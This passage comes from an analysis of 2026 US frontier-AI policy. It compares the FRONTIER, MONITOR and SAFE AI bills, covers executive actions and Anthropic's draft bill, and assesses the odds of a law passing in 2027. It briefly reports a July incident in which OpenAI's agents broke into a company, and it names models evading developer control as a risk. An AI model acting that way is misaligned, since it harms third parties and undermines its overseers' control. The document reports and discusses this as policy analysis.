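While those talks continued, 20 organisations and five individuals wrote to Thune and the Democratic leader, Chuck Schumer, in a letter published by ARI (2026). The main catastrophic-risk groups signed, including the Center for AI Safety Action Fund, the Future of Life Institute and Encode AI. So did Consumer Reports, Public Citizen, Public Knowledge and the Institute for Family Studies, a conservative research group. Common Cause and Common Sense Media signed too, months after falling out over the Californian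 ballot measure on chatbots. Alex Bores signed as an individual. No union or creators' organisation signed.

The signatories set three minimum demands:

1. The government, not the companies, should set binding and enforceable safety standards.
2. Independent evaluators should have to examine models before companies deploy them, including inside the company.
3. Federal law should be a floor, so that states can add stricter rules.

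The coalition described the risks as "plausibly existential", but its demands were moderate. It did not ask for a pause, a licence or new liability. The third demand also shows some solidarity, because Public Knowledge signed the letter asking Congress to protect state frontier laws as well, even though its own concerns about state law had been met before it supported the July FRONTIER Act.

### Three proposals in December

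Sara Jacobs and Don Beyer, both Democrats, and Celeste Maloy, a Utah Republican, published an outline of the SAFE AI Act on 19 November and a draft of the full text on 2 December. Senator Adam Schiff, a California Democrat, announced the MONITOR Act the next day, according to a release carried by Targeted News Service. Trahan had also revised the FRONTIER Act. All three proposals would create a regulator in the Commerce Department and a system for evaluating advanced models.

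The comparison below draws on *The strongest AI bills yet* (Hashim, Irwin and Ford, 2026). A dash means the paper describes no such provision.

| | Revised FRONTIER Act | MONITOR Act | SAFE AI Act draft |
|---|---|---|---|
| Safety standards | No binding federal standards | Government approval before release | Binding standards set by the government |
| Testing | Independent organisations | Independent organisations | Government evaluators inside companies, before internal or public use |
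| Power to block a model | Yes | Yes | Yes, with emergency orders |
| Liability | – | – | Developers liable for a model's unintended actions against third parties |
| Limits on the pace of development | None | None | The regulator could limit growth in capabilities or inputs |
| Stronger state laws | Stay in force | Stay in force | Stay in force |
| Start date | – | – | Emergency powers almost at once, most other measures after 18 months |
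| Sponsors | Trahan (D) | Schiff (D) | Jacobs (D), Beyer (D), Maloy (R) |

The MONITOR Act would make it illegal to release a model until the government approves it, as with a new drug. The SAFE draft would instead require models to meet standards and let the Commerce Secretary intervene if one seemed too dangerous. The first approach makes companies wait for approval, while the second relies more on officials to notice a danger and act. An understaffed agency would therefore delay safe models under the MONITOR Act and miss dangerous ones under the SAFE draft.

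An independent testing organisation may go easy on a company that can hire a different tester next year, as credit-rating agencies did with the banks that paid them before 2008. Government testers don't depend on the company's fees, but politicians set their budget and instructions. Because the SAFE draft uses government testers, the law would depend more on who is president.

The SAFE draft's liability clause could have applied to the July attack, in which OpenAI's agents broke into a company. Because OpenAI had not intended the break-in, the company might have been able to hold it responsible for the losses. In California officials' view, the attack did not even require an incident report.

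The most novel provision concerns AI that does AI research. Hashim and colleagues explain that the regulator could set "bounds on the rate of growth in capabilities" and require companies to keep a specified level of human oversight. They conclude that the regulator could in effect ban fully automated research. If a company wanted thousands of agents to design, train and test its next model with nobody checking the intermediate steps, the regulator could require a person to approve each training run, which would slow the work enough for people to follow it. Employees who signed Pacing the Frontier in July had asked for roughly similar tools, though through international work.

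The SAFE draft meets all three of the September letter's demands. The revised FRONTIER Act meets the second and third but lacks binding standards. The MONITOR Act also meets the second and third, and its approval requirement achieves much of what the signatories wanted from standards.

The letter did not necessarily produce these provisions. Office of Rep. Sara Jacobs' *Jacobs, Maloy, Beyer Release Outline For Sweeping, Bipartisan AI Safety Legislation* (2026) quotes Beyer attributing the bill's urgency to recent incidents and experts' warnings. The idea of monitors inside companies has an even clearer source in Dario Amodei, who proposed it on 12 September. The next day, Schiff called independent monitors one of the most promising suggestions (Schiff (2026), in *With AI Rapidly Evolving, Congress Cannot Afford to Sit on its Hands*). A company's chief executive may therefore have done more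 for that provision than any advocacy group.

The protection of state laws is the advocates' best claim to influence. Preemption shrank from a three-year override of state laws in June to catastrophic risk alone in July, and by December the bill would not displace any stronger state law. The July change came before the elections, so the Democratic landslide can't explain it. The December change is harder to credit to advocates, because Trahan would need fewer Republican votes in the next House. Obernolte, who had wanted preemption from the start, is still talking to her but is not formally a sponsor of the revised bill.

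### Executive action

The president signed an executive order on frontier AI a few days before Obernolte and Trahan published their June draft. The order called for a voluntary framework that would give the government access to top models up to 30 days before release, and it disclaimed any licensing requirement, according to Lawfare's *The Many Open Questions About the Trump Administration's New De Facto AI Model Licensing System* (2026).

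The administration soon went beyond voluntary access. On 12 June the Commerce Department made Anthropic withdraw its two most advanced models by using export controls, which restrict what companies may supply to foreigners. Anthropic restored the models on 1 July. OpenAI later limited the initial release of GPT-5.6 at the government's request. Lawfare's analysis calls the result a licensing system in practice, and Hashim and colleagues say the MONITOR Act would formalise the administration's current approach.

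Security concerns are a more likely explanation for the June measures than the July incidents, which came too late to be the cause. Mythos had shown what a frontier model could do in a cyberattack, and export controls are a national-security tool. Advocates had long asked for testing before release, but there is no good evidence that they persuaded anyone in the administration. A political motive is also possible, because Anthropic had annoyed the White House by opposing preemption in 2025.

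In early December the White House's Super Intelligence Force gave frontier developers until 31 December to hire outside safety auditors. The July incidents, the September warnings and the coalition letter all came earlier and may have contributed. The deadline required little of the companies that matter most, Anthropic and OpenAI, which had already agreed to outside evaluators in September. No federal statute requires such auditors, so it is unclear what the task force could do to a company that missed the deadline.

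These measures went further in six months than Congress had in three years, but a president can drop them as easily as Trump revoked Biden's reporting rule. The withdrawal of Anthropic's models lasted only 19 days. *Trump Administration Refuses to Release Information on AI Testing Framework* (2026), from The Information, reports that officials would not disclose details of the voluntary framework as of early November. This secrecy is another weakness, because advocates can't easily defend a safeguard, or show that it has lapsed, without knowing what it is.

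### The chances of a strong law in 2027

The day after the midterms, Hashim predicted that a bill stronger than the original FRONTIER Act would pass in the first few months of 2027. He expected companies to soften their opposition to avoid upsetting Congress or a possible Democratic president in 2028. Part of his forecast has support, since every December proposal is stronger than the July bill in at least one respect and Democrats will chair the committees where that bill stalled.

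The Senate is still a serious obstacle because Democrats will need at least four Republican votes there for most bills, and Maloy is the only Republican in either chamber sponsoring any of the three proposals. Hawley and Kennedy have offered their own bills, which makes them plausible votes for a compromise, though a senator who wants a kill switch may not support a licensing system. In the House, Republican Nathaniel Moran has argued that his party should answer voters' worries with safeguards that still let America move fast, a position that seems closer to the FRONTIER Act than to the SAFE draft.

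President Trump can veto any bill Congress passes. Signing one close to the MONITOR Act would mostly confirm what his administration already does, but it would also require him to keep doing it, and he still opposes robust regulation. In Baumgartner and colleagues' study, advocates of policy change rarely won within two years when the administration opposed them. AI gets far more public attention than most of the issues in that study did, so the odds are probably better here, but the finding is a reason to doubt a forecast that a bill will become law within a few months.

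Companies are also drafting bills. In October Politico obtained a draft that Anthropic had circulated in Congress. According to Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Quietly Pitches Congress a Draft AI Safety Bill, Politico Reports* (2026), the government could block a model only if it posed a foreseeable and imminent risk of killing or seriously injuring more than 50 people, or of causing over $1 billion in damage. The danger would have to come from a biological weapon, a cyberattack or a model evading its developer's control. The draft would override some state laws, and companies could pay their own evaluators as long as payment did not depend on the results.

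Much depends on the meaning of "imminent". An evaluator might find that a model can guide a novice through making a pathogen, even though nobody knows of anyone who is trying. The risk would be foreseeable, but a company's lawyers could argue that it isn't imminent until a particular attacker appears. California uses similar casualty and damage figures to decide which risks a company must plan for, while Anthropic's draft would use them to limit when the government may act.

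Hashim (2026), in *Anthropic’s weak AI bill undermines its ‘safety first’ approach*, argues that the draft is much weaker than the FRONTIER Act and might make it legally harder to stop a dangerous release than it is now. An Anthropic spokesperson called the draft's contents "sensible policies" that the company had promoted since June, the month the government forced it to withdraw two models. A company that has been through this has good reason to want clear limits on official power. A company that cared about safety might also have good reason to want them, since officials can misuse a vague power to block models. But a high threshold combined with preemption would leave both the federal government and the states less able to act.

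Finally, all three proposals face a timing problem. Bills expire when the current Congress ends in early January, so the sponsors will have to start again. If Trump signed the SAFE draft into law in April 2027, most of its rules would not take effect until October 2028. Government evaluators would have worked inside the companies for about three months by the time the next president took office.
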